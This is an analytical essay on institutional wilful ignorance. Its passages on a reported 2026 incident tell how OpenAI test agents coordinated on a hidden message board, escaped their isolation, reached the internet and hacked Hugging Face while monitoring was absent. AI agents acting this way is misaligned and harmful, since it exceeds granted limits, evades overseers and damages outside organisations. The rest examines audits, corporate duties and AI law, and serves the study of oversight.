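The two Robodebt officials kept a warning from their superiors, but two employees of OpenAI, the company behind ChatGPT, say they sent theirs directly to top executives, who read it and carried on. *OpenAI ignored employees who warned it wasn't doing enough about security*, a New York Times article by Frenkel, Volz and Freedman (29 September 2026), describes emails that the two employees sent months before OpenAI's models attacked other organisations.

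### The emails

The employees wrote that OpenAI was not properly monitoring its newest models while testing them. Executives replied that testing had to proceed as quickly as possible so the models could be released on time. The employees say the company then added no security measures. DT Next, an Indian newspaper that carried the full article, also quotes employees who said that colleagues had raised similar concerns for months, and that managers had dismissed the concerns or acted too slowly.

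An OpenAI spokesperson, Drew Pusateri, told the Times that the company takes every safety report seriously and has internal channels for them. He added that it had slowed some development and recognised "a need to move faster" on security. In his published comments, he neither confirmed nor disputed the emails.

The Times is suing OpenAI and Microsoft for copyright infringement, which both companies deny, and the article mentions the lawsuit. The dispute might make the newspaper less inclined to give OpenAI the benefit of the doubt. But its reporters saw the messages themselves, so the story doesn't depend only on what unhappy employees remember. The messages aren't available to other people, and the article doesn't name the executives who replied or give the dates.

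If the account is accurate, filtering can't explain what the executives did, because the warning reached them and they answered it. They knew that employees thought the monitoring was inadequate, but they may not have known, or even suspected, that the models were misbehaving.

### The Hugging Face incident

In July 2026, OpenAI was testing how well several models could find and exploit security flaws. The models ran as agents, using software tools to work through tasks on their own. They were supposed to work separately and stay off the internet, but they found ways to communicate, reached the internet and broke into Hugging Face, a website where developers share AI models and data.

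The fullest outside account is METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026). METR, a research organisation that evaluates AI systems, worked on it with a researcher from Redwood Research. They found that about 1,200 agents had exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files on an improvised message board, and that about 700 had joined the attack.

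OpenAI had signs of trouble before then, according to OpenAI's own technical report:

- In late May, an internal team saw an agent using a message board, and saw agents reaching the internet without permission.
- On 27 June, a monitoring tool raised an alert. Responders traced it to a security test in which agents were using a message board, and the on-call staff advised that the test need not stop.
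- On 5 July, after the agents' activity had knocked out an internal system, responders found that somebody or something had taken administrator-level control of it. They took it offline and made repairs, and testing resumed on 7 July.

The main attack on Hugging Face took place from 11 to 13 July. Hugging Face announced on 16 July that an intruder had got in. Forlini (2026) recounts in *OpenAI, independent firms publish reports on rogue AI attack on Hugging Face* that OpenAI contacted the company on 17 July as a worried customer. OpenAI did not connect the attack with its own agents until 20 July.

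By OpenAI's account, the leaders who handled the 5 July incident did not know about the message board or understand why the agents' messages mattered. Yet one team had seen the board in May, and responders had identified it again on 27 June. This looks like filtering, since at least two parts of the company had the information and it didn't reach the people responsible for the response. Metz and Stone, in *OpenAI says it could have reacted sooner to prevent AI hack*, write that OpenAI "knew" in late May that its models were reaching the internet. One team knew, but that doesn't mean the company's leaders did. Kornhauser's example of a corporation with a fraudulent sales manager raises the same difficulty.

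The responders may also have understood the facts but misclassified them. OpenAI had told the agents to hack things, so on 27 June an alert about hacking could have looked like a sign the test was working. OpenAI says in *The Hugging Face incident and other third-party impact from misaligned models* that it first saw the attack mainly as a security issue. It later concluded that the models had resorted to methods nobody intended in order to solve hard tasks. A security team naturally looks for how an intruder got in and how to keep it out. The early July repairs dealt with those problems but did not change the agents' behaviour, and the agents set up a new message board within days. Van der Heijden and Kuipers describe a similar pattern in the Dutch benefits case.

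This explanation fits the on-call staff but not the executives in the Times article. OpenAI may have had both problems, with some warnings never reaching executives and others reaching them but changing nothing.

### What the August reports leave open

OpenAI and METR both published their findings on 26 August, a month before the Times article. Neither publication settles whether executives ignored a warning.

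In *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026), a summary for general readers, OpenAI admits to weaknesses in how it escalated early signs but doesn't mention any emails to executives. The technical report concentrates on technical lessons, and in it OpenAI says that a separate review of how it responds to such incidents was still under way. If OpenAI publishes that review, one would expect to read about the emails there.

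METR's investigation couldn't have settled the matter because OpenAI limited it to events between 26 June and 13 July, which left out emails from the spring. The terms also excluded the earlier incidents during training and OpenAI's own investigation. OpenAI could remove non-public information from the published text, although METR says that nothing important to the conclusions was removed without a note saying so.

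METR took no payment, but it used roughly $400,000 of free access to OpenAI's models for its experiments. Its investigators write that concern about discouraging other companies from inviting outsiders in affected some of their drafting and redaction decisions, though they stand by their conclusions. METR can investigate future incidents only if companies let it in, so an outside reviewer can have a reason to go easy on a company even when it wants nothing for itself.

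Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Offers Straight-Laced Postmortem Of The HuggingFace Hack*, complains that OpenAI's technical report contains almost nothing about its employees' reasoning. This seems the most important omission for anyone asking why employees let the test continue. We know what the on-call staff decided on 27 June, but not whether they thought the activity was harmless, lacked the authority to stop it, or worried about annoying the researchers.

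Mowshowitz also noticed that OpenAI writes in the summary that some early signals "should have" triggered an earlier response, but in the technical report that they "could have". Only "should have" admits a failure. This difference doesn't support much of a conclusion, since different people may have drafted the two texts, but a court would care about it.

Courts may eventually produce better evidence. Alabama's attorney general subpoenaed OpenAI in August, and other states' attorneys general asked the company to preserve internal documents (Sabin, 2026, *OpenAI had warnings before its agents broke out*). A subpoena that covered the emails could show who read them, what other information those readers had and whether anyone followed up.

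### Why a deadline doesn't prove wilful ignorance

An executive who tells staff to keep to the schedule may be making a bad decision without avoiding any information. In a hypothetical case, executives receive 40 requests for extra precautions before a launch, each of which would take three days. Granting them all, one after another, would delay the launch by 120 days. If the executives refuse them all and a disaster described in one of the requests then happens, the email refusing that request will look terrible. To judge the decision fairly, we would also need to see the other 39 requests.

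This warning was unusual because it was about monitoring rather than a particular fault. Executives were told that if a fault arose, they might not find out. They declined to add monitoring, so they stayed ignorant of whatever it would have picked up.

Whether this was wilful ignorance in Sarch's sense depends on what the executives suspected, and some courts would also ask why they refused. An executive might refuse because the monitors would take a fortnight to install, or because they might find something that would delay the release and the executive would rather not know about it. The reply about release dates is consistent with either reason.

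The information may have been fairly easy to get. OpenAI already had automated monitors that read a model's written reasoning for signs of misbehaviour. It used them on many of its major training runs and on most of its internal coding agents, but not on the tests that led to the attack. OpenAI calculates that its current monitoring would have alerted the security team more than a day before the agents breached Hugging Face. But the company has improved its monitoring using what it learned from the incident, so the version available in June might have done worse.

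OpenAI had a good reason to switch off some safeguards during these tests. It wanted to measure what the models could do, and a safeguard that blocks hacking makes a model look less capable than it is. That reason doesn't apply to monitoring, because a monitor that only alerts staff need not affect the score.

The release date also explains less than it first appears to, because OpenAI says the model responsible for most of the attack was a research prototype it never intended to release. OpenAI did later release the other model, GPT-5.6 Sol, and the tests of the two models may have shared staff and equipment, so pressure to release Sol could still have affected both. But nobody has shown that the employees' emails concerned either model or this kind of test. If they concerned different tests, they are evidence of the executives' attitude to monitoring, but not of a missed chance to prevent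 this attack.

A record of the decision would help more than the deadline does. A note with a reason and a review date, like the school meals director's, would suggest forbearance, though perhaps unwise forbearance, while an order never to raise the matter again would look much more like wilful ignorance.

### Older warnings, and warnings from outside

In AsiaOne's *OpenAI employees warned about operational security lapses for years, sources say* (2026), a Reuters report from 4 November, five people describe operational security concerns that staff took to senior leaders and the board, some of them before ChatGPT's launch in late 2022. Some employees came away thinking that management cared more about keeping up with Google and Anthropic than about security.

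They worried that outsiders could steal OpenAI's technology. For example, anyone with access to the company's code could see the details of many projects they didn't work on. OpenAI replied that it invests heavily in security and keeps much of its most sensitive work in separate, restricted stores.

In October, prosecutors charged an OpenAI engineer with hiding a recording device in an executive conference room. Several former employees said they weren't surprised, though tighter control of the code would not have prevented that. Prosecutors also allege that he used an internal AI tool to find documents about executives' visits to Saudi Arabia, which is closer to what staff had warned about.

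These complaints make it more believable that executives put speed first, but they don't confirm the emails about testing, since they concern a different fault. The employees were also inferring their leaders' priorities from conversations, and people whose advice was overruled to meet a deadline may be too quick to conclude that nobody cared.

Outside researchers who reported security flaws to OpenAI had mixed experiences. In July, the security firm Hacktron told OpenAI that it had found a way into the company's systems. Dane Stuckey, OpenAI's chief information security officer, wrote that it was "pretty sad" that the firm had gone to such lengths. He later apologised, and OpenAI paid the researchers $6,500. In September, researchers at the Objective-See Foundation reported another flaw through OpenAI's official reporting programme, where the report stalled. It reached the right engineers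 only after one of the researchers, Patrick Wardle, contacted Stuckey and some friends at the company directly. OpenAI then fixed the flaw. The company maintains that it acted immediately on the flaws researchers brought to it.

Filtering alone could explain Wardle's experience, since the warning got stuck in the official channel and people acted once they heard it first-hand. But the two employees who emailed executives had bypassed any such channel, and it didn't help them.

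### Robinson's account of a reactive culture

David Robinson spent three and a half years at OpenAI, where he helped draft its safety framework and oversaw the safety reports for 12 major launches. He resigned in the autumn of 2026 and explained why in The Atlantic. According to *OpenAI safety employee quits, says ‘time for trial and error is over’* in The Indian Express, his main complaint is that OpenAI releases systems and then strengthens their safeguards when problems emerge. He thinks powerful AI needs the kind of precautions engineers take with aircraft and nuclear power stations.

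Mint's *‘No place to grow artificial minds’* quotes Robinson, who traces the company's approach to "unimpeded optimism about being able to solve problems as they arise". This explanation differs from the four considered so far. An overconfident executive can read a warning, believe it and still carry on, because he expects to fix the problem when it appears. He isn't avoiding knowledge, and he need not be protecting his job.

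Fixing problems as they arise has some merit, because a company can learn a lot from small failures it couldn't have predicted, provided they stay small and reversible. Robinson and OpenAI seem to disagree mainly about whether they will. OpenAI answered that it makes sure its models "don't become more capable than we can safely manage" and pauses training or holds models back when it needs to.

Robinson saw OpenAI's launches more closely than most critics. But employees who resign and write essays about it are not typical, and he was criticising a company whose safety reports he had overseen. According to Tom's Hardware's *Former OpenAI safety employee says company’s safety culture is broken*, he felt he should have stayed to argue for a change, but found this nearly impossible because the company was moving so fast.

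Mint also reports that OpenAI's head of safety had left earlier and that the company had recently dismissed three researchers for breaking its rules on sensitive information. Even if the dismissals were justified, they could discourage other employees from raising concerns.

### Meta and evidence that nobody collected

The OpenAI employees complain that executives ignored what they were told. In 2025, researchers at Meta, which owns Facebook and Instagram, accused the company of deliberately limiting how much there would be to report.

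The Washington Post reported in September 2025 that current and former Meta employees had given the US Congress documents about research into children's use of virtual reality. The employees alleged that company lawyers had discouraged researchers from collecting evidence of harm to children. Two former researchers, Jason Sattizahn and Cayce Savage, made similar allegations to a Senate subcommittee that month. Meta denied the allegations, saying that the employees had selected documents to support a false story and that the company had approved nearly 180 studies on social issues, including young people's safety, since 2022.

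Researchers could have completed 180 studies without asking the question that the lawyers feared, so the number of studies doesn't refute the allegation. But lawyers can also have legitimate reasons to limit what researchers collect. Sattizahn said a manager had told him to delete a recording in which a teenager described adults making sexual advances to his younger brother in virtual reality. Meta pointed out that privacy law requires companies to delete information collected from children under 13 without a parent's consent.

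One could test that defence by checking what happened to the finding after someone deleted the recording. Privacy law might forbid Meta to keep a particular child's words, but it would hardly stop a manager from writing that young children seemed to be using the product and meeting strangers there, and from ordering a study with proper consent. The privacy explanation is much more credible if managers did that than if they dropped the subject once the recording was gone.

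If the allegations are true, Meta's would be a clearer case of wilful ignorance than OpenAI's, because an instruction not to collect evidence is a deliberate action to avoid knowledge. The US Supreme Court's test requires such an action, and leaving an email unanswered probably wouldn't qualify. But Meta's case would be harder to prove from company files, because researchers who were kept from collecting evidence have no findings to leak, whereas the OpenAI employees have emails they can show reporters.

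### Did the companies act before or after exposure?

OpenAI and its rivals have taken some expensive precautions, which suggests that their executives don't always put release dates first. But if the executives acted only when outsiders could see the problem, the precautions are weak evidence of how they act in private.

| Step | Date in 2026 | What the public already knew |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI repaired the internal system that its agents had compromised | 5–6 July | Apparently nothing |
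| OpenAI disclosed its part in the Hugging Face attack | 21 July | Hugging Face had announced the intrusion |
| Anthropic disclosed that its models had breached three organisations | 30 July | OpenAI's incident, but apparently not Anthropic's |
| OpenAI announced that it had paused some training for two weeks | 18 August | The Hugging Face attack |
| OpenAI paused training of its most advanced models | Late September | Several earlier incidents |
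| OpenAI withheld GPT-6.1 Astra | 28 September | Several earlier incidents |

Apart from the early July repairs, every step came after Hugging Face's announcement on 16 July. OpenAI published its first account five days later (Metz, *AI models breached Hugging Face's system during capability test*). OpenAI deserves some credit for working out its own involvement and telling Hugging Face, but it was slower to give details. Fortune's *AI executives demand OpenAI release more details* (2026) describes pressure from others in the industry and says that OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, avoided journalists' questions while the investigation continued. OpenAI (2026) promised a technical report and said that its Safety and Security Committee would oversee the review.

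The August pause came after the attack became public (Forlini, 2026, *OpenAI says it paused AI training for two weeks*). OpenAI also kept its largest planned training run on hold, at what it called significant cost. It restarted that run on 28 August, according to its own *Path to Astra*, two days after publishing its report on the incident. Two days might be enough if OpenAI had already finished the necessary work, but outsiders cannot check whether it had.

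Anthropic, one of OpenAI's main rivals, disclosed its own incidents apparently before anyone else had exposed them. Some dated back to April. Anadolu Agency reported the disclosure on 30 July. In a post of 31 August, *Improving our alignment and security efforts*, Anthropic said it had halted external cyber evaluations and paused some of its riskier training for several weeks. But once OpenAI's agents made headlines, any AI company had reason to search its records and announce what it found before somebody else did. Meta and Google also disclosed incidents.

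These other incidents weaken the case that ignored warnings caused the Hugging Face attack. If models at four companies escaped from tests, and employees are known to have emailed executives about it at only one, perhaps nobody in the industry had adequate controls. Daniel Kokotajlo, a former OpenAI employee who now runs a research group, told the Times that "in some sense" this was OpenAI's own problem, but that other companies were not much better.

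The decision about GPT-6.1 Astra is the best evidence on OpenAI's side. The Times itself reports that the company withheld the model because of concerns from its own researchers. Executives gave up a release after employees raised a problem, the opposite of what the emails describe. OpenAI may have known that the Times story was coming, since it appeared the next day and reporters normally ask a company for comment before they publish. But the company is unlikely to have withheld its newest model just to get better coverage.

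By September, executives had at least two reasons to behave differently. They had seen what unmonitored agents could do, so a similar warning was now easier to believe. Another incident would also have done them much more harm, because state attorneys general were asking for documents and journalists were watching. Only the second reason depended on the Hugging Face attack becoming public. The attack and the publicity came within days of each other, so the effects of the two reasons can't be separated by timing.

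One case suggests that OpenAI didn't always act quickly, even during this period of scrutiny. In June, its systems gained access to an online portal of Medicare, Australia's public health insurance scheme. OpenAI found out in August, told the Australian government on 10 September and admitted it on 6 October, almost four weeks later. It therefore took between 10 and 40 days to tell the government, depending on when in August it found out.

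OpenAI did report the access in the end, so it didn't ignore a warning. Its delay is closer to that of the UN agencies that told donors about fraud only after they had finished investigating. OpenAI may have needed the time to establish what had happened, but the people who ran the portal couldn't start their own checks until somebody told them. To judge the delay, we would need to know what OpenAI was doing during those weeks.

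### Shares, careers and personal gain

In most of the programmes considered so far, an official's career interests can in principle be separated from any money he receives for looking away. The school meals director's salary, for example, doesn't rise when he ignores a false invoice. At an AI company, executives and many employees own shares, so a decision that helps the company's prospects may make them richer as well as more secure in their jobs.

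Suppose, with invented numbers, that an executive owns $50 million of her company's shares. Delaying a release to improve monitoring would reduce the company's value by 2 per cent and cost her $1 million. Going ahead carries a 1 per cent chance of an accident that would halve the company's value and cost her $25 million, so her expected loss is $250,000. Her shares therefore give her a reason to ignore the warning.

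By the definition used here, this executive has not received personal gain for looking away, because nobody has offered her anything and the money doesn't come from a wrongdoer who wants her to keep quiet. But she is $750,000 better off on average, and it would be odd to say that the money didn't influence her. She may also expect a promotion if the launch succeeds, or lose her post if it slips. If losing her post means forfeiting shares she hasn't yet fully earned, she can't lose the job without also losing money.

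Shares can also make an executive more careful. In this example, she would do better to delay if the chance of an accident were above 4 per cent. At 5 per cent, going ahead would cost her $1.25 million on average. An executive who wants to protect her shares therefore has a reason to find out whether the risk is 1 per cent or 5, and so to listen to the employees. From society's point of view, her calculation is wrong because it includes damage to other companies only if that damage affects her own company's share price.

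Reuters notes that extra security could slow OpenAI's progress and complicate its plans to sell shares to the public. An executive who expects to sell some of her own shares soon after the public sale may care a good deal about a delay this year and much less about an accident in three years. The people below her could also keep quiet for fear of losing their shares, a fear that AI workers mentioned in one survey.

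An executive may also sincerely believe that her company is more careful than its competitors, and that if it slows down, a worse one will take the lead. Officials who want to keep a programme running have the same motive on a smaller scale. Will DePue, a former OpenAI researcher, wrote that in such tense competition AI leaders "can't sacrifice velocity for security". An executive who believed this would make the same choice as one who cared only about her shares, and the belief would be easy to hold because acting on it also makes her rich.

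None of the reporting shows what shares the executives who answered the emails owned, or whether they thought about those shares. A researcher with access to the company's records could compare executives who were about to sell shares with those who had none to sell, when both had received similar warnings about similar tests. If the second group delayed more often, the prospect of selling shares probably influenced the decisions. If both groups went ahead at the same rate, competition or overconfidence would be a better explanation.

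## Audit trials and legal duties meant to make overseers act

*Truth-Telling by Third-Party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms* (Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues, 2013) describes a two-year trial in the Indian state of Gujarat that changed who chose the auditors of factory pollution, who paid them and whether anyone checked their work. Researchers could hardly run a similar trial on AI executives, changing what they stand to gain from a release and then observing how they treat the next warning.

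### Auditors who worked for the polluter

In 1996, Gujarat's High Court began requiring annual environmental audits of factories likely to pollute heavily. An audit team visits in three seasons, measures what comes out of the chimneys and drains, and reports to the factory and the state's pollution regulator. The factory chooses and pays the auditor.

Under the rules, a factory that filed no audit could lose its water and electricity, and an auditor who filed false reports could lose his licence. Yet before the trial, the regulator, the auditors and the factories all told the researchers that the reports were unreliable. Factories paid about 24,000 rupees (roughly $480) for an audit, while a proper one at a textile plant cost about 40,000, so many auditors can't have taken all the measurements they reported.

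The regulator therefore knew that something was wrong and had the power to disqualify auditors, but it gave their reports little more than a formal review. Its officials thought the readings too inaccurate to use for enforcement. That was a fair reason not to shut down a factory because of an audit, but it did not justify failing to send somebody to repeat a few measurements. Factory owners asked the High Court to scrap the audits because the regulator never followed them up, but they lost the case.

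### What changed when somebody else paid

The trial covered all 473 eligible factories in the regions around Ahmedabad and Surat. About half stayed under the old system. For the rest, the researchers and the regulator made these changes:

- The researchers assigned each factory an auditor at random, and the factory had to accept that auditor.
- The auditor received a fixed fee of 45,000 rupees from a central pool.
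- Staff from independent engineering colleges returned unannounced to repeat a random 20 per cent of the readings, usually within a couple of weeks.
- In the second year, pay depended on accuracy. The least accurate quarter of auditors received 35,000 rupees per audit, the next quarter 40,000 and the most accurate half 52,500.

Late in the second year, the colleges also repeated readings at some factories still under the old system, whose auditors weren't expecting it. Those auditors had reported that 93 per cent of factories were within the legal limit for dust from boiler chimneys, and that 73 per cent were only just within it. The colleges found that 59 per cent were over the limit.

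Across all the pollutants, about 56 per cent of readings under the old system were within the limits, but auditors reported that about 85 per cent were. If they never reported a compliant reading as a violation, they hid roughly two-thirds of the violations. Under the new system, the gap between reported and real compliance fell from 29 percentage points to 5. By the same calculation, auditors hid about one violation in seven.

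In the second year, 15 audit firms worked under both systems at once, and they reported more violations where the new rules applied. This is good evidence that the rules mattered more than any difference in honesty between the auditors working under each system. The evidence is a little weaker when the comparison also adjusts for how much each factory was actually polluting (p = 0.12).

Duflo and colleagues introduced the changes as a package, so they can't say which had the largest effect. Higher pay alone would probably have done little. They estimate that taking real measurements cost an auditor about 26,000 rupees more than making up the numbers, while the average fee rose by only 21,000. An auditor who thought only about the next payment would have taken the higher fee and kept inventing numbers.

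Being checked seems to have made auditors more accurate, since their accuracy at factories under the old system improved after the colleges had repeated one of their readings there. The pollution that auditors reported also jumped when the accuracy bonus began, and Duflo and colleagues take this as a sign that the bonus worked. But auditors also received new factories at the start of that year and had just learned how the researchers scored their accuracy, so the bonus may not explain the whole increase.

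### When a regulator acts on what it learns

About six months after the last audits, factories under the new system were polluting less than those under the old one, by 0.21 standard deviations (a measure of how widely readings vary). Nearly all the improvement was in water pollution, and it came from the dirtiest factories. The share of readings within the legal limits rose by less than 3 percentage points, which could be due to chance. The 0.21 estimate also partly reflects a few very dirty factories under the old system, and capping the most extreme 1 per cent of readings reduces it to 0.11.

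The regulator's enforcement record may explain why only the dirtiest factories cleaned up. When inspectors found a factory over a limit by less than half, the regulator ordered a disconnection or threatened closure in fewer than 10 per cent of cases, so a factory that was 20 per cent over had little reason to fear an honest audit. The regulator took one of these steps in over 70 per cent of cases when a factory was at more than ten times the limit.

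The trial can tell us only a limited amount about overseers, because it changed the auditors' incentives but not the regulator's. More accurate reports reduced pollution because the regulator was already willing to punish extreme violations. They might achieve nothing where an overseer ignores every report. Even in Gujarat, about 30 per cent of the factories in the trial filed no audit in a given year, although the law allowed the regulator to close them. Some had a good reason, such as having changed their products or shut down.

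*The Value of Regulatory Discretion* (Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues, 2018) reports a second trial that the same researchers ran alongside the first. The regulator doubled the rate of inspections at some factories and had to choose the extra visits at random. Compliance at these factories rose only slightly. The random visits turned up fewer extreme violators than the visits the regulator chose for itself.

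When the regulator could choose which factories to inspect, it visited half of them less than once a year but might visit those it expected to be dirtiest ten times a year. Duflo and colleagues estimate from a model that these targeted inspections reduced pollution three times as much as the same number of random inspections would have. They also find that the regulator knew little about how much each factory was polluting, and that better monitoring would reduce emissions.

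The regulator's leniency towards moderate violators looks more like forbearance than deliberate ignorance, since it sent inspectors to the worst factories ten times. Perhaps it had limited staff and wanted to use them where they would do the most good. But an overseer who preferred not to find violations could use the same freedom to choose sites and inspect only clean factories. The school meals director could guard against this by choosing most of his inspections himself and the rest at random. Some of the random visits would be wasted, but no supplier could count on being left out.

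### Why a penalty for knowing can reward ignorance

A company deciding whether to test its own product is in a different position from Gujarat's regulator, because the results may be used against the company. Suppose, with invented numbers, that a new product has a 20 per cent chance of having a fault that will injure people. A test costs €1 million and always finds the fault. Repairs cost €20 million. If the fault injures someone, a court will fine the company €60 million, but only if the company knew about the fault.

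If the company doesn't test, its expected penalty is zero. If it tests and releases the product regardless of the result, its expected penalty is €12 million (20 per cent of €60 million). It would do better to repair any fault it finds, which brings the average cost of testing to €5 million (€1 million for the test and €4 million for repairs). Not testing is still €5 million cheaper. A bigger penalty for knowing about a fault wouldn't make the company test, just as it wouldn't have helped with the school meals director who preferred not to look.

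A duty to inquire changes the company's calculation. Under such a duty, the court would also impose the €60 million fine when a fault injures someone and the company did not run a test that any reasonable company would have run.

| Rule | Average cost of not testing | Average cost of testing and repairing |
|---|---|---|
| Fine only if the company knew | €0 | €5 million |
| Fine also if it failed to run a reasonable test | €12 million | €5 million |

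The company should now test. A court would also find this rule easier to apply than wilful blindness, because nobody would have to prove what an executive suspected.

A regulator could also fine companies for skipping tests, without waiting for someone to get hurt. Skipping the test saves a company €5 million. If the regulator checked one company in five, the same proportion as the readings repeated in Gujarat, the fine would have to be more than €25 million to make testing worthwhile.

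But the company could spend less by commissioning a token test for €100,000 that never finds anything. If the law accepts any test, the company saves €4.9 million on average and has a certificate to show the court. Somebody therefore has to judge whether the test was any good, and if the company hires that person too, the judgment may be unreliable, as Gujarat's dust readings were.

### Directors and red flags

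Many large American companies, including OpenAI and Anthropic, are incorporated in Delaware, where company directors already have a limited duty to find out about breaches of the law. The duty is named after *In re Caremark* (1996), a case about a health-care company accused of paying doctors to refer patients. The court said that directors must try in good faith to set up a system that brings them this information.

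In *Stone v. Ritter* (2006), Delaware's Supreme Court held that directors are liable if they completely fail to set up a reporting or control system, or if they have one and consciously fail to monitor it. Directors who ignore signs of wrongdoing that have reached them may therefore be liable.

*Marchand v. Barnhill* (2019) shows how the duty can apply when warnings never reach the board. Contaminated ice cream from Blue Bell Creameries had killed three people. Managers had received reports of contamination for years, but the board had no committee or regular procedure for food safety, and its minutes recorded no discussion of those reports. The Delaware Supreme Court let a shareholder's lawsuit proceed. The directors couldn't excuse themselves by saying managers hadn't passed on the warnings, because the directors had made no effort to receive them.

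The duty is weaker than it sounds. Shareholders have to show bad faith, not just carelessness. They sue on the company's behalf, so any damages go to the company rather than to the people it harmed. A company with few shareholders also has few people who can sue.

Courts have mostly applied the duty to breaches of the law and have been reluctant to extend it to business risks. If directors of an AI company hear that staff aren't monitoring a test properly, they might answer that no law required the monitoring. A new safety law could therefore affect directors beyond its own penalties, because ignoring such a warning would then mean ignoring a possible breach of the law.

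### The cheap check that nobody ran

Shareholders and prosecutors usually have to work out from minutes and emails what a company's leaders knew. Perrier (2025), in *Operationalising Extended Cognition*, suggests that they also consider how easily the company could have found out. He argues that a company has a weaker claim to ignorance if staff could have discovered a fact in seconds by searching their own files than if the search would have taken archivists a month.

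Perrier gives each available check a score between 0 and 1:

score = (1 − ε) / (1 + T/τ)

T is how long the check takes, ε is the chance that it gives a wrong answer, and τ is a reference time that depends on the context. If τ is one hour, a six-minute search with a 5 per cent error rate scores about 0.86, while a nine-hour search with a 1 per cent error rate scores about 0.10. The company's score for a fact is the score of its highest-scoring check.

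If the score is high enough and nobody ran the check, Perrier would say the company had constructive knowledge, meaning that the law treats it as having known because it ought to have. One of his examples is a company that never runs a routine bias test on its software for screening job applicants. He reserves wilful blindness for companies that deliberately avoid an easy, reliable check. In his example, a regulator warns a financial firm about transactions that suggest someone is evading sanctions. A search would find the transactions in seconds, but a senior manager tells staff to run no new searches until the next scheduled audit.

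Most of the evidence of wilful blindness in this example comes from the warning and the manager's order. The score also shows that the search would have been easy, but companies skip many easy searches without suspecting anything. If a company ran 10,000 checks, each with a 1 per cent chance of a false alarm, staff would have about 100 false alarms to investigate.

The score also depends on numbers that somebody has to choose. If τ is ten minutes rather than an hour, the six-minute search scores 0.59 instead of 0.86, which might put it below the threshold. Perrier leaves the thresholds to future research. He tested the method only in a toy simulation with 62 invented documents, which he designed to show a clear contrast between a modern company and an old-fashioned one.

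A company might also lower its score by keeping messy files. Perrier proposes measuring what share of legally important facts a company can establish, and treating a low share as a sign of negligence. This would help, but a court would still need to know what share is normal for similar companies.

The ease of a skipped check is one useful piece of evidence, because it rules out some innocent explanations for skipping it. For example, if OpenAI could quickly have added its existing monitors to the tests that led to the Hugging Face attack, the effort required would be a poor excuse for leaving them out.

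### Human oversight in European AI law

The European Union's AI Act tries to ensure that someone close to an AI system has the power to intervene. It applies its strictest rules to "high-risk" systems, such as those that help decide who gets a job or a welfare benefit. Under Article 14, providers must design these systems so that people can understand their limits, override their results and stop them. Under Article 26, organisations that use them must assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training and authority. An amendment has postponed these duties until December 2027 for some systems and August 2028 for others.

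The Act doesn't require this overseer to be independent. She may work for a manager who wants the system to keep running, and the Act gives her no special protection if she stops it. EU data protection law does more for data protection officers, who advise organisations on personal data and check how they use it. An employer can't tell these officers how to do that job or penalise them for doing it, and they report to the highest level of management. Lawmakers could give the same protection to people who oversee high-risk AI.

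Independence wouldn't help much without expertise, and the UNOPS review committee had neither. It also wouldn't change a bad policy. An independent overseer at the Dutch tax authority could have rejected a computer's choice of whom to investigate, but parents would still have faced the all-or-nothing rule.

Under the Act, an organisation that has reason to think a high-risk system is dangerous must suspend its use and tell the provider and the authorities. It must also monitor the system while it runs, so it can't avoid this duty by not looking. But for most high-risk uses, the provider assesses its own system before it goes on sale. Where the Act requires an outside assessor, the provider normally chooses and pays for one that the authorities have approved.

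| Arrangement | Who chooses and pays the checker | Who receives the findings | Who must act |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gujarat, old system | The factory | The factory and the regulator | The factory, with the regulator able to punish it |
| Gujarat, new system | The researchers chose, and a central pool paid | The factory and the regulator | The same as before |
| EU AI Act, most high-risk systems | Nobody, because the provider checks itself | The provider, with records available to the authorities | The provider |
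| EU AI Act, outside assessment | The provider, from an approved list | The provider, with the authorities told of refusals | The provider, which can't get a certificate otherwise |
| California, internal safety reports | Nobody, because employees report what they see | Officers and directors, every quarter | The company must reply to the employee but need not agree |

### Warnings and audits at American AI companies

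The Californian reports in the table come from the Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act, which took effect in January 2026. It bars developers of the most advanced models from punishing certain employees for warning the authorities or their superiors about a catastrophic risk or a breach of the Act. The larger developers must also let these employees report anonymously and must update them every month on the company's response.

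This mainly addresses filtering. A middle manager can't quietly drop a report that has to reach the directors within three months, and the directors can't easily deny later that they received it. In a *Caremark* lawsuit, the report could be the red flag that the directors are accused of ignoring.

The law might not have helped the two OpenAI employees who warned about poor monitoring. It protects only employees whose job is to deal with the risk of serious safety incidents. Someone who feared only that a model might reach the internet during a test might not qualify, because a catastrophic risk means, roughly, a danger of more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or of over $1 billion in damage, from a single incident. In any case, the two employees' warning had already reached executives by email.

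California doesn't require outside audits, but Illinois will require annual ones from 2028. In September 2026, six technology companies signed a voluntary White House accord that provides for outside auditors. Anthropic has promised to let independent evaluators work inside the company, and OpenAI has said it will do the same.

The Gujarat trial suggests judging all of these by who can replace the auditor. If an AI company can hire a different auditor next year, one who wants to keep the work has a reason to be lenient, however well qualified. It also matters whether anyone outside the company sees the findings before the company has agreed the wording. The accord has no legal force, so a company that broke its promise by ignoring its auditor would not be breaking the law.

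Embedded evaluators could see more than an auditor who visits once a year, because they could watch tests as they happen. But they would need the company's permission, and METR's investigation of the Hugging Face attack showed that depending on a company for access can put pressure even on evaluators who take no payment. Paying evaluators from a central pool wouldn't remove this pressure unless someone other than the company also controlled access.

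Some of the Gujarat reforms would suit audits of AI companies well. A second evaluator could repeat a test on a saved copy of the same model, whereas a factory's emissions change from day to day. Assigning auditors at random would be harder, because few people have the skills and they would need time to learn each company's systems. Duflo and colleagues suggest assignments of more than a year for auditors who need this kind of learning time, such as those who check complicated accounts.

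The lack of clear limits in AI audits is a more serious difficulty. Gujarat's auditors and the colleges that checked them measured dust against the same limit, 150 milligrams per cubic metre. If AI auditors have to decide whether a company's safeguards are "adequate", two honest auditors may disagree, and nobody can pay them according to their accuracy.

### Audits as ritual and warnings nobody writes down

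Critics object that audits can become a ritual in which everyone aims just to complete a report. This happened under Gujarat's old system, and the reforms didn't entirely fix it. Under the new system, 39 per cent of the dust readings were still just below the limit, compared with 14 per cent when the colleges repeated them. Factories also knew the date of each audit in advance, so they could run their cleaning equipment for the day. An AI company that knows when its evaluators are coming could do something similar.

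The trial also lasted only two years. Duflo and colleagues warn that in a longer programme, the people who repeat the readings might start colluding with the auditors. The researchers tentatively estimate that the reform cost $1,300 per factory and brought benefits of $7,300, but the cost excludes what factories spent on running their pollution equipment. The benefits would shrink if the checks became a formality.

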